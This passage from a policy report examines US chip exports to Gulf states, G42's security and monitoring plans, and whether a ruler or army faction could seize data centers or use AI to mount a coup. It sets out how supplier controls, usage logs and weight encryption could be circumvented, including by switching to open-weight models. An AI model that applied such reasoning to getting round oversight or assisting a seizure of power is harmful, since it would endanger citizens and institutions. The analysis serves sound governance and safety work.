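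Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule keeps a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved buyers. These are probably the buyers on the July list, in which case the armed forces are still exempt.

A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to verify their location. This could help find smuggled chips, but it would not detect a ruler in Abu Dhabi misusing chips that were exported there legally.

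### What the conditions require

G42 has described its security measures in more detail than either government has. It says its "Regulated Technology Environment" includes guarded buildings, controlled logins, staff screening, constant monitoring and separation of regulated machines from the rest. The UAE's ambassador to Washington also promised regular audits in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* describes the system as pioneered by G42 and approved under BIS guidelines. By March 2026, the US State Department was calling it operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

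G42 also plans a "Common Operating Picture", a system that would continuously show American officials where its US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The company wants to use cryptography to track work on the chips down to single tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the plan but called it "a voluntary framework".

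The table sets out the main published conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Who checks | What a breach costs | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved buyers in the UAE | The recipient and all end users must be on the list, or the exporter needs a licence | Exporters, then BIS | Penalties under US export law; possible loss of approval | Diversion |
| Security standards | Guarded sites, controlled logins, staff screening and logs | G42, with audits | Not public | Theft and diversion |
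| Customer screening | Data centers must find out who owns or controls their customers | Data centers, then BIS | Future export restrictions | Chinese remote access |
| Reporting | Not public for the 2025 licences; G42 also plans a live view of its chips | BIS for the licences | Not public; the live view is voluntary | Diversion |
| Limits on Chinese technology and staff | G42 must cut its ties to Huawei; Microsoft must restrict people from embargoed countries | Microsoft under its contract, BIS under its licences | Not public | Espionage and theft |
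| Matching investment | The UAE must fund US data centers at least as large as its own | The two governments | Not public | A decline in the US share of computing power |

US export law allows prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Such penalties work best against people and companies with something to lose in the United States, such as an American exporter or an Emirati company that needs more chips. They would do little to deter someone who expects to control a government within days.

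Compliance can also be hard to judge from outside. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies, but these reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. Under the published conditions, American officials could call this either a successful separation or a change of ownership in name only.

### Whether any condition covers domestic use

Nearly all the published conditions deal with diversion, theft or espionage. The exception is the matching investment condition, which has more to do with American industry. None clearly forbids a Gulf government from using the chips against its own people or institutions, though a few phrases could be read as doing so.

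The Microsoft agreement covers "responsible AI", and the 2025 framework mentions efforts to deploy AI infrastructure responsibly. Either might include a ban on some kinds of surveillance or repression. When BIS announced the July 2026 rule, it praised the UAE's commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology. But BIS didn't define misuse, and the rest of the rule concerns trade in sensitive goods.

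G42's planned monitoring comes closer to guarding against a coup, because a record detailed enough to reveal a Chinese customer could also reveal that a ministry had suddenly taken over thousands of chips. Helberg told Congress that the system would help to show that nobody was using G42's clusters in ways that break US or UAE law. But US export law places few limits on how an Emirati ministry uses approved chips in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE's rulers make UAE law, so a use they had authorized by decree would violate neither.

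An unpublished term may deal with domestic use. The unpublished documents include the UAE framework, the Microsoft agreement, the export licences and the detailed requirements for G42 and Humain. Still, American and Emirati officials have had good reason to publicize a human rights condition, since it would answer some of their critics. They have talked at length about chips reaching China and hardly at all about what Gulf governments do at home, so such a condition probably doesn't exist or is weak.

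US export law allows restrictions on human rights grounds. BIS has a "crime control" category to support human rights abroad, and it has blacklisted Chinese companies for helping to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In the Gulf, however, the US has loosened controls. The July rule lets UAE agencies receive some crime-control items and certain military goods without individual licences.

Security measures meant to prevent theft could still stop some coups. An officer who wanted to use G42's chips against the government would have to get past staff screening, controlled logins and logs, just as a Chinese spy would. He would probably need several accomplices, and any of them might report him. The same measures offer much less protection against someone who can give orders to the people who run them, and at G42 Sheikh Tahnoun is in charge of most of the security.

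The exemption for the armed forces is more worrying. The UAE's Ministry of Defense can buy any number of chips for itself without a licence, while a data center now needs one from BIS to provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of 750 H100s. The published rule doesn't require the ministry to adopt G42's security system or show anyone how it uses the chips. General end-use rules still apply, but they cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction and the armed forces of certain other countries.

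The ministry would also need the weights of a capable model and people who could run it, and there's no public evidence that it has bought a large cluster. But the rule lets the ministry, the part of the state that a coup most depends on, own, operate and use the chips itself. That would remove the American staff who now make Stargate UAE or Microsoft's data centers hard to misuse.

### The debate over the deals

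Supporters of the deals argue that American chips come with American rules. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November 2025 approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating AI abroad. In the fullest version of the argument, published in War on the Rocks, a Gulf state that builds on American technology comes to depend on American chips, software and administrators, all of which Washington can audit or withdraw. If Washington refuses to sell, Gulf buyers can go to Huawei, which already has a cloud region in Riyadh and would scrutinize them less.

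The argument also applies to coups to some extent. Microsoft's engineers in Abu Dhabi could refuse an order, and the company would suffer at home if it helped overthrow a government. A Chinese supplier might face less pressure. The UAE also seems to have chosen American technology, at least in public. Al Otaiba said his country was "all in on American tech" and not hedging.

But China is a limited alternative supplier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 China made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States, measured by output, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. China needs most of those chips itself, so it couldn't easily fill a five-gigawatt campus. War on the Rocks acknowledges that there was no documented wave of Gulf customers moving to Huawei when American rules became stricter, although some used the option to bargain. Huawei could probably supply enough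 chips for a ministry's surveillance system, however, so a US refusal to sell would do more to prevent very large data centers than to prevent domestic misuse.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) makes the main case against the deals. It shares two writers with the Carnegie study, so the two works aren't independent. It argues that the July rule gave up control over computing power for very little in return. The security conditions on earlier shipments came with export licences, which approved buyers no longer need. G42 may keep its security system, and Morgan Lewis expects measures of this kind to shape what US officials look for in other companies. But an approved company would now be following such rules because it had said it would, rather than to get a licence.

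Just Security also warned that the July rule removed limits on Chinese access to chips in the UAE. The November rule restored controls on large-scale remote access. Washington moved quickly to address the danger from China, but it has made no comparable correction for the UAE's armed forces.

US leverage also weakens once the chips arrive, because a server in Abu Dhabi doesn't need a new licence to keep running. The United States can still refuse to sell the next generation, and data centers replace their chips every three to six years, so a Gulf government that wants to stay near the frontier has reason to comply with US conditions. This could influence a ruler who is planning the next decade, but it would matter far less to a plotter who needs the machines only briefly.

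Enforcement depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has many other tasks. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that, at about the time BIS exempted G42, the head of the agency said its enforcement was understaffed. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but watching for smuggled goods in one of the world's busiest trading hubs is already a large job.

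An administration that wants money and military help from a government will find it harder to punish that government for how it treats its own institutions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chips for G42 only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment promises. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's trillion dollars of investment in the United States and its support in the Iran war as reasons for the better treatment.

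The most disputed example is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The Wall Street Journal found that Aryam Investment, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, bought 49 percent of it, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The purchase came just before Trump returned to office in 2025 and months before his administration approved chips for G42. When Democrats in Congress asked Helberg about it, he disputed the premise of improper conduct and called the UAE an "incredibly important partner". World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy. The timing doesn't prove otherwise, and the case against the deals doesn't depend on a connection.

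### Safeguards that would bear on a coup

If the current conditions weren't written with coups in mind, better ones could be, but they would be difficult to enforce. A Gulf court or regulator might enforce a safeguard against a rebellious colonel, but it can't be expected to enforce one against the ruler who appoints its members. How well a safeguard constrains a ruler therefore depends on how much of it operates outside the country.

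Suppliers could begin with contracts that bar customers from using AI to seize power. Where a ruler can make most steps toward a self-coup legal before taking them, a list of forbidden acts would be harder to evade than a ban on unlawful seizures of power. The list might include using AI to detain members of the Federal Supreme Council, disable another emirate's forces or spy on possible heirs to the throne.

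The contract could also require disputes to be settled outside UAE courts. Microsoft's president said in 2024 that the company could take G42 to arbitration in London. But arbitration takes months or years and usually ends in a payment, which a new ruler with access to a sovereign wealth fund could afford. The supplier's main leverage would be its ability to stop the service at once, and the clause would mainly help by giving its staff a clear reason to do so.

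The king or his officials will negotiate these terms. They would probably accept a clause against palace coups more readily than one against self-coups, because the first protects the king from his relatives.

Independent audits could check whether customers keep to such terms. War on the Rocks proposes that American auditors review the logs of Gulf data centers, and that lenders and cloud companies make human rights audits a condition of their support. G42 already promises security audits, which could be extended to cover government use. Auditors could also test whether a ministry's AI obeys an illegal order from one leader, which would reveal singular loyalty. Secret loyalties would be much harder to find and would require access to the model itself as well as the logs.

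An auditor in Abu Dhabi needs a visa, access to the building and probably repeat business from the client. The US government would have to insist on his access. It will have a chance to do so if G42 and Core42 haven't become American companies by April 2027, because they must then apply to stay on the approved list. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The three officials could make audits of government use a condition of approval. No such deadline applies to the armed forces, so BIS would have to change the rule to cover them.

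A government could also buy its AI from several suppliers. If the army, the police and the royal court used systems from different companies, a plotter would have to corrupt or copy more than one system. The eight American companies on the July list make this practical in the UAE. But the ruler's officials would have to set up and maintain the division, and he could order them to end it. The division would also achieve little if G42 hosted all the systems, because whoever controlled G42 could cut off several at once. Using several suppliers would therefore help more against an insider than against a ruler, unless other powerful people, such as the rulers of the smaller emirates, insisted on having their own systems.

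Usage records are easier to keep out of a ruler's reach. An American operator could automatically send a copy of its logs to the United States, where nobody in Abu Dhabi could delete them. G42's planned monitoring might provide a basis for this if it recorded government use and stored the records abroad. The supplier would control the copies, and an American court could protect them.

The UAE would have a serious objection, because a foreign power could see from the logs when its ministries were busy and perhaps what they were working on. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reports that at a meeting with American officials in March 2026, the UAE said it wanted closer alignment with US technology while preserving its sovereign decisions. A compromise would be to record only how much computing power each agency used and for which broad purpose,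 and to have a third party hold the details under seal. Even complete records could help stop a coup only if someone abroad read them in time and was willing to act, and chips that the Ministry of Defense runs for itself might not produce any records.

Keeping the most capable weights out of the Gulf would be a stronger safeguard, because a government can't order the handover of files that aren't in the country. The developer could do this itself by running its best models elsewhere and serving Gulf customers over the internet. Where weights must be stored locally, War on the Rocks recommends hardware-bound enclaves, which would keep the weights encrypted and decrypt them only on chips verified to be running approved software. If the developer held the keys abroad, it could refuse to release them.

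The Diffusion Rule would have given the US government control over exports of the strongest models' weights, but BIS has removed that control. BIS can still intervene in other ways. In 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after an export directive from BIS, and the Commerce Department fully reversed its position weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). US power over AI models is therefore considerable but hard to predict. Export limits on weights also wouldn't stop anyone with enough chips from running open-weight models, so the limits would protect against a coup only if the models already available aren't capable enough to support one.

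The most direct safeguard is to build the largest data centers in democracies. Companies and their home governments could enforce this without any Gulf official's cooperation. It might not cost much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war, a data center in the UAE was worth only about 3.5 percent more over its lifetime than one in the United States. A year's delay to an American project would cost more, about 5.5 percent, so the US could make up the difference by approving power connections faster.

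A ruler could still rent AI from abroad, but he would have no building to seize if the supplier cut him off.

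## Whether a host government could seize a data center and use it

A host government that wanted more from a data center than its operator would allow could send soldiers to take it over. Amodei treats this as a real but secondary danger in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize or extend power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He writes that the governments of the non-democratic countries "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AIs inside for their own ends.

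Amodei worries about these countries less than about China because most of them have no company that develops frontier models. They could run such models at large scale, but a data center wouldn't enable them to build better ones. In a footnote, he adds that these data centers don't pose much risk unless they are very large, and that they might help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them. On balance, he advises caution about placing very large data centers where the rule of law is weaker. He has commercial reasons to lean either way, since his company competes with OpenAI but has also taken money from Gulf investors.

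Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much stronger warning almost a year before the announcement of Stargate UAE. He expected the clusters then being planned to train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If companies built them in Gulf dictatorships, he thought the rulers might steal the model weights or end up "physically seizing the datacenters" once the race to AGI became intense. He thought even an unspoken threat would give them power over the United States, as their oil did in the 1970s. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and building AGI data centers abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

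Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the US government later authorized what Aschenbrenner had warned against. But so far most of the world's AI computing power is still in the United States, and OpenAI has mainly presented Stargate UAE as a place to serve users. Amodei's fear that a dictator would seize the means to run AGI therefore fits the Gulf better than Aschenbrenner's fear that a dictator would seize the means to build it. Running AGI could be enough for a coup, but neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner explains how a government that seized a data center would get the AIs there to work for it.

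### Soldiers at the gate

If an army unit seized Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts after they opened at the size Epoch AI projects, the soldiers would hold very expensive equipment. Epoch AI estimates the cost of this phase at $7.6 billion, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say in their Carnegie Endowment study (2026) that IT equipment accounts for the large majority of what a data center costs to build. If Nvidia's GB300 generation fills the site, it would contain roughly 100,000 processors in about 1,400 racks.

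A seized data center would still need electricity from outside the site. State utilities would keep supplying it if the president had sent the soldiers, but a colonel who sent them would also have to hold power stations and substations. Otherwise, whoever still controlled the grid could switch the site off, and the backup generators would run only until their fuel ran out.

Soldiers who seized a data center might not have a model to run. OpenAI's staff could shut the system down from abroad, perhaps before anyone reached the servers. If OpenAI encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, the soldiers couldn't use the files. Nobody outside the project seems to know whether it does this. The soldiers would also need credentials for the software that assigns work to the machines. They could threaten the engineers on site, but OpenAI could cancel those engineers' accounts, and a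 careful operator wouldn't give any one engineer full access.

Without OpenAI's software, the new owners would have to set up the cluster again with their own. This takes specialists, and the UAE has more of them than most countries its size. Khazna's staff know the buildings, and G42 already runs AI clusters. Many of these people are foreigners who could leave if the border stayed open. Soldiers could make them stay, but would have trouble telling whether delays were deliberate.

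Spare parts would be less of a problem, at least at first. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half of them to the chips. Even if each of those chip faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about a tenth of its chips in a year at that rate. Newer racks may fail more often, and a broken cooling pump can stop many chips at once. But the government could take parts from idle machines at the site, and when the site is running a model rather than training one, a failed rack doesn't have to stop the others.

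The suppliers and the US government could also retaliate outside the data center, where the soldiers would have no control. OpenAI could close the accounts of every Emirati ministry, Nvidia could end its technical support, and Washington could stop chip exports to the whole country and freeze Emirati assets. According to the Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, the Gulf states hope that offering their partners cheap, large-scale computing will bring them a source of wealth after oil and more global influence. But few foreign companies would put their models in a country that had just seized someone else's data center.

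A seized data center would probably be useless for the first days and perhaps weeks, then useful for a year or more if the new owners obtained a model and kept the engineers. Most coups succeed or fail within days, so it would probably not help the plotters until the coup was over, and sending troops to seize it would reveal their plot. The plotters also couldn't hide the site. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that Iran bombed Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and the plotters' opponents could find a seized one just as easily.

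A ruler already controls the territory and can wait before seizing a data center. Suppose he has used OpenAI's models to run his ministries, then begins to use them against the other emirates, and OpenAI finds out and cuts off his access. Seizing the data center might let him continue. The seizure would then come in the middle of a self-coup, after he had used the AI for the early stages under an ordinary contract.

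### How much work the machines could do

The method that Davidson and colleagues use gives a rough idea of what the ruler would gain. With 253,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent use, the first phase would perform:

253,000 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

That would be about 2,000 workers if a human brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and 20 million if it performs 10<sup>13</sup>.

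The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. It comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which compares four ways of estimating that computation. One starts with the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections, and each carries a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. The range widens further because it is unclear how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each signal.

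In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the human brain. At that rate, the seized site could do the work of about 200,000 people. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a "very conservative upper bound" of 10<sup>14</sup>, which would raise the figure to at least two million. A commenter on the post objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that ordinary chips handle such sparse activity very differently.

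Davidson and colleagues favor the higher estimates of the number of AI workers. They think recent progress in AI suggests that matching a person takes relatively little computation, and they expect AI to find further savings once it does AI research, for instance by sending easy requests to smaller models. They also point out that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American works about 1,800. At that ratio, 200,000 AI workers could do the work of nearly a million full-time employees.

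All these figures assume an AI that uses computing power as efficiently as a brain and can do any work a person can do at a desk. If it needed a hundred times as much computation for the same work, the range would fall to between 20 and 200,000 workers.

Other estimates start from existing models rather than the brain. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number a person gets through when reading, thinking and writing. Their estimate for all of OpenAI's computing power is about 7 million workers in the article and "tens of millions" in its abstract. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert labor in half an hour. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi site would be equivalent to about 500,000 experts working at any moment. Both estimates fall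 within the range of the brain-based estimates, but they count only tasks that the models of the time could already do. A plotter would also need help with tasks those models couldn't do, however many copies were running.

Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei asking readers to imagine 50 million people in a data center, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The highest estimate for Stargate UAE's first phase is less than half that number. At its full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028, Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents. Carlsmith's preferred figure would make that the equivalent of 1.6 million workers, within a full range of 16,000 to 160 million.

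### Open-weight models

The soldiers in Abu Dhabi had chips but perhaps no usable model. They could download an open-weight model, which is available to anyone. These models trail the best closed ones, so the soldiers would have weaker AI than OpenAI had, but they wouldn't need OpenAI's files, keys or cooperation. A supplier that withdraws its model therefore lowers the value of a seized data center without making it worthless.

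A government that already owns chips gains even more from open-weight models because it doesn't have to seize anything. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte when compressed, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips can run it. More servers can run more copies at once.

The clusters that Gulf companies own and run themselves are much smaller than Stargate UAE, but they could still give a conspiracy a large staff if the AI were good enough. Dubach reports that Humain's first deployment was 18,000 GB300s, equal to about 45,000 H100s, which could do the work of about 36,000 people at Carlsmith's preferred figure. Humain's own plan for late 2026 was smaller, at about 6,000 chips, or 12,000 workers. The 35,000 processors that Washington licensed for G42 in 2025 could do the work of about 70,000. The UAE's Ministry of Defense, which no longer needs a licence,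 could buy a cluster of similar size.

Some of the work a ruler might want done takes little computing power. Suppose the UAE's government wants a model to read everything that 11 million people there say and write, at 10,000 words per person per day. That is about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens a day. A large open-weight model might use 40 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, so reading one day's words would take roughly 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The seized site could finish in about a minute, and a cluster of 18,000 GB300s in about five minutes. Recording and transcribing all those conversations would be harder than reading them.

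A larger site would be more useful for work that keeps improving with more computation, such as weapons research or searching for weaknesses in another country's networks. Identifying unhappy officers in a small country probably depends more on the quality of the model and the ministry's access to private messages than on the number of chips.

The workforce figures also hold only if the AIs obey. Zvi writes that the advantage goes to whoever has the most AIs "willing to cooperate with them". Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and if a model refused to plan a rival's arrest, running more copies of it wouldn't help. A developer can keep adjusting a closed model and monitor how customers use it, but once it publishes a model's weights, it can't adjust or monitor the copies on other people's machines.

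### Whether sunk investment invites seizure

Governments have a long record of taking foreign oil companies' property. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in 1971 as an "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, the host government needs it and offers good terms. Afterward, the company can't move its wells and refineries, so the government can demand more. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied oil nationalizations between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and institutions were weak. By the same reasoning, if AI became very valuable, a data center in a country with few checks on its ruler would be more tempting to take.

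Taking property is easier than using it. In 1951, Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which owned the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British technicians left, and a boycott kept most buyers and tankers away. Production fell by more than 90%, and two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister. Egypt did better after it nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out, but Egypt replaced them and kept traffic moving until war closed the canal.

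A seized data center would be more like the canal in one respect, since a government with enough skilled people could keep it running. It would also be harder to boycott than an oilfield, because Iran had to sell its oil abroad to benefit from it, whereas a ruler who wanted AI to watch his rivals would use all of the output himself.

But chips lose value much faster than oil in the ground. A government that took an oilfield in 1972 could still be pumping from it 50 years later, but one that takes a data center will soon need the same suppliers again. The company's bargaining power therefore recovers with each new generation of chips and models.

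The threat of a cutoff deters a ruler only while he still has something to lose. In 2022, Western sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines and ask for their planes back. Russia passed a law that let the airlines keep the planes, and they held on to more than 400, worth about $10 billion. The airlines kept most of them flying, helped by parts taken from other planes or imported through third countries. The leasing companies had no further service to withhold. An AI supplier that cut off a Gulf government completely would be in a similar position, because it would have carried out its main threat just when the government had the most reason to seize the machines.

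The Gulf monarchies mostly took over their oil industries by negotiation. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept many of the foreign staff. Abu Dhabi took 60 percent of its main oil concessions by 1974 and left Western companies with the rest. These governments gained control without losing the engineers or the customers. If they follow the same course with AI, they will buy more of the chips, train their own operators and ask for better terms whenever a contract is up for renewal.

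In Abu Dhabi, much of the property may already be Emirati. If Epoch AI is right that G42 probably owns Stargate UAE's chips, soldiers who seized the site would cut off OpenAI's use of the chips without taking them from OpenAI. OpenAI would lose less money than an oil company that lost its wells, and most of the sunk investment at risk would belong to G42, which the president's brother controls. That investment would then deter a seizure less than the government's fear of losing future chips and models.

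### Getting the same thing without soldiers

A government can pressure an operator without physically seizing its facilities. In August 2010, the UAE's telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging services in October because it had no way to monitor them. Three days before the deadline, it said the services now complied with Emirati rules. Neither the regulator nor BlackBerry's maker explained what had changed.

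An AI operator might face similar demands. Officials could ask it to reserve capacity for the security services, accept staff chosen by the state, or relax its limits on what a ministry may do with a model. Each request could look like ordinary compliance with local law, and the operator would weigh refusal against the risk of losing a building worth billions of dollars. By making demands instead of seizing the data center, the government would keep its access to the best models, updates and engineers, which a seizure would put at risk.

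But the operator would know what it had agreed to. Its managers in California could refuse, and an employee who disliked the arrangement could tell a newspaper. A ruler would therefore find it easier to get small concessions that he could defend in public than help with something obviously illegal.

Getting AI through an ordinary contract is even easier. Envisioning's *Gulf States* lists an Abu Dhabi plan to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027. Such a plan is not a coup, and much of it may just speed up permits, but Davidson and colleagues warn that loyal AI in government offices could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier, even if the army never used any. They think this could end in an executive coup. They also think it most plausible that someone who eventually seizes power starts out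 wanting much less. A ruler might begin by replacing slow officials with AI and realize only later that nobody is left in the ministry who could refuse an order.

The supplier could stop a ministry from using its model against political rivals if it noticed in time. But requests to summarize a file or rank a list of names look much the same whether the names belong to permit applicants or to supporters of a rival prince. By the time the supplier objected, the ministry would have connected its records to the system and moved its work there, and could switch to an open-weight model on its own chips. The new model might perform somewhat worse, but the ministry would keep everything else it had built.

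This counts against the claim that hosting makes an AI-enabled coup feasible sooner. A contract is the easiest way for a ruler to get AI into his government, and it works just as well with a data center in Virginia. Seizure requires a data center on his own territory, but it is slow, conspicuous and expensive. Hosting helps him more by letting him pressure the operator than by letting him seize the data center. Owning chips helps him most, because he can keep using them after every foreign supplier has left, when only people inside the state could still stop him.

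## Institutional depth and the record of coups in the Gulf

Institutional depth is the degree to which courts, legislatures, armed services, officials and customs can stop a leader or faction and survive a change of leader. The third premise is that the Gulf monarchies have little of it. Their lack of elected governments isn't enough to show this, because institutional depth is different from democracy. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, but judges and officials would probably resist a prime minister who ordered the army to arrest his rivals.

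Neither efficiency nor wealth gives a government institutional depth. Officials who can issue a permit in an hour may carry out an unlawful arrest just as quickly, and Qatar already had a large oil income when princes overthrew its emirs in 1972 and 1995. A dynasty's survival doesn't show that its rulers are safe either. The Al Nahyan family has ruled Abu Dhabi since the eighteenth century, but three successive rulers died in plots by their relatives between 1922 and 1928. An AI-enabled coup could likewise replace a ruler and keep his family on the throne.

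### What the indices measure

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* scores 179 countries using ratings by country experts. Its liberal democracy index combines elections and political freedoms with a "liberal component", which covers civil liberties and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. Freedom House, an American organization, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties.

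| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| V-Dem electoral democracy, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| V-Dem liberal component, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 18 (2026 edition) | 9 (2025 edition) | 84 (2025 edition) |

The liberal component comes closest to measuring institutional depth, and both monarchies score low on it. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country zero out of four for judicial independence and says that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers.

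But these ratings mainly concern courts, legislatures, elections and the press, and don't cover whether a king's brothers, another emirate or a rival commander could stop him. Jordan's liberal component is 0.76, slightly above that of the United States. Yet *Middle Eastern monarchies* (Roberts 2021) recounts how the Jordanian authorities put the king's half-brother, a former crown prince, under house arrest in 2021 after what the press called a coup attempt. The royal family dealt with him privately instead of putting him on trial.

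The World Bank's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) combines 35 sources, including business surveys and expert assessments, into six measures of how people perceive a government. On a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, the UAE scores 1.57 for government effectiveness, 0.88 for rule of law and −1.09 for voice and accountability, according to an unofficial copy of the figures in HistorySaid's *United Arab Emirates*. In recent years the United States has scored somewhat lower than the UAE for effectiveness and far higher for accountability. Saudi Arabia has scored above the world average for effectiveness and below the UAE for accountability.

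The UAE can have both a good World Bank score for rule of law and a zero from Freedom House for its judges, because the World Bank's measure includes contract enforcement, property rights, policing and crime. A foreign investor in Dubai can reasonably expect a court to enforce a lease, but that doesn't mean a court could stop a ruler.

V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, which the V-Dem Institute calls the largest one-year decline in the country's history. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and the score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Other raters disagree about how serious the decline is. Pew Research Center reports that the Polity Project stopped classing the United States as a democracy, while Democracy Without Borders notes that Freedom House still rates it "free", despite one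 of the sharpest declines among countries in that category. The gap between the United States and the Gulf is still very large by any of these measures.

But low scores aren't a good guide to where coups happen, and the Gulf's own history is better evidence. V-Dem rates Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso above both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, yet soldiers overthrew the governments of all three between 2020 and 2023.

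### Rulers who lost their thrones

Yemen's is the only monarchy on the Arabian Peninsula to have disappeared, but individual monarchs have been less secure than their regimes (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In some cases the ruling family agreed to replace the ruler before anyone moved against him. In others a relative took power and sought the family's agreement afterward, which is a palace coup. Much of what historians know comes from British archives, memoirs and official statements, and they still disagree about who initiated several of these removals.

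The Saudi royal family removed King Saud in 1964 after a six-year struggle with his half-brother, Crown Prince Faisal. Senior princes had made Saud give up control of the government in 1958, when the treasury was nearly empty. He took it back in 1960 and lost it again in 1962. In March 1964 he demanded his powers back and gathered the Royal Guard around his palace in Riyadh. Faisal had the National Guard surround the palace, and the king's men didn't fight. Religious scholars then issued a ruling that gave Saud's powers to Faisal, and dozens of princes endorsed it. In November, princes and scholars deposed Saud.

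Some historians describe this as a family rescuing the country from a king who mismanaged its money, and others as a struggle for power that the winners later justified. Either way, it was closer to a family deposition than to a coup, because the people with the best claim to choose a king had consented. Saud himself gave in only after soldiers had surrounded him.

In Abu Dhabi, members of the Al Nahyan family asked Britain, which then handled the emirate's defense and foreign relations, to help them replace Sheikh Shakhbut with his younger brother Zayed. Shakhbut had ruled since 1928 and was reluctant to spend the new oil income. On August 6, 1966, a British official told him the family wanted him to go, while a British-led local force, the Trucial Oman Scouts, surrounded his palace. He argued, then left the country by plane. British officials had wanted him gone for years, so historians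 dispute whether they or the family took the lead.

The family had no such role in Oman. Sultan Said bin Taimur had kept his son Qaboos under close supervision in the southern city of Salalah for several years. On July 23, 1970, a small group of men led by a friend of Qaboos entered the sultan's palace there. Said wounded himself in the foot during an exchange of shots, then signed an abdication, and a British military plane took him out of the country. The British officers who commanded his army had agreed to support Qaboos. Britain long treated the coup as an Omani affair. Since the release of government files, some historians have concluded that British officials planned much of it, while others give more credit to Qaboos and his friends.

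Qatar's prime minister, Khalifa bin Hamad, took power in February 1972 while his cousin, the emir, was on a hunting trip in Iran. Khalifa was already the heir and ran most of the government. The army backed him, leading members of the family accepted him, and Saudi Arabia supported the change. In June 1995, while Khalifa was in Switzerland, his son Hamad deposed him. Hamad was crown prince and defense minister, and had run the country from day to day for several years. Troops secured the main sites in the capital without a fight, and state television showed leading Qataris greeting the new emir. Some of them reportedly hadn't known why Hamad had invited them. Khalifa's supporters tried to restore him in February 1996, but the authorities stopped them and later put more than 100 people on trial.

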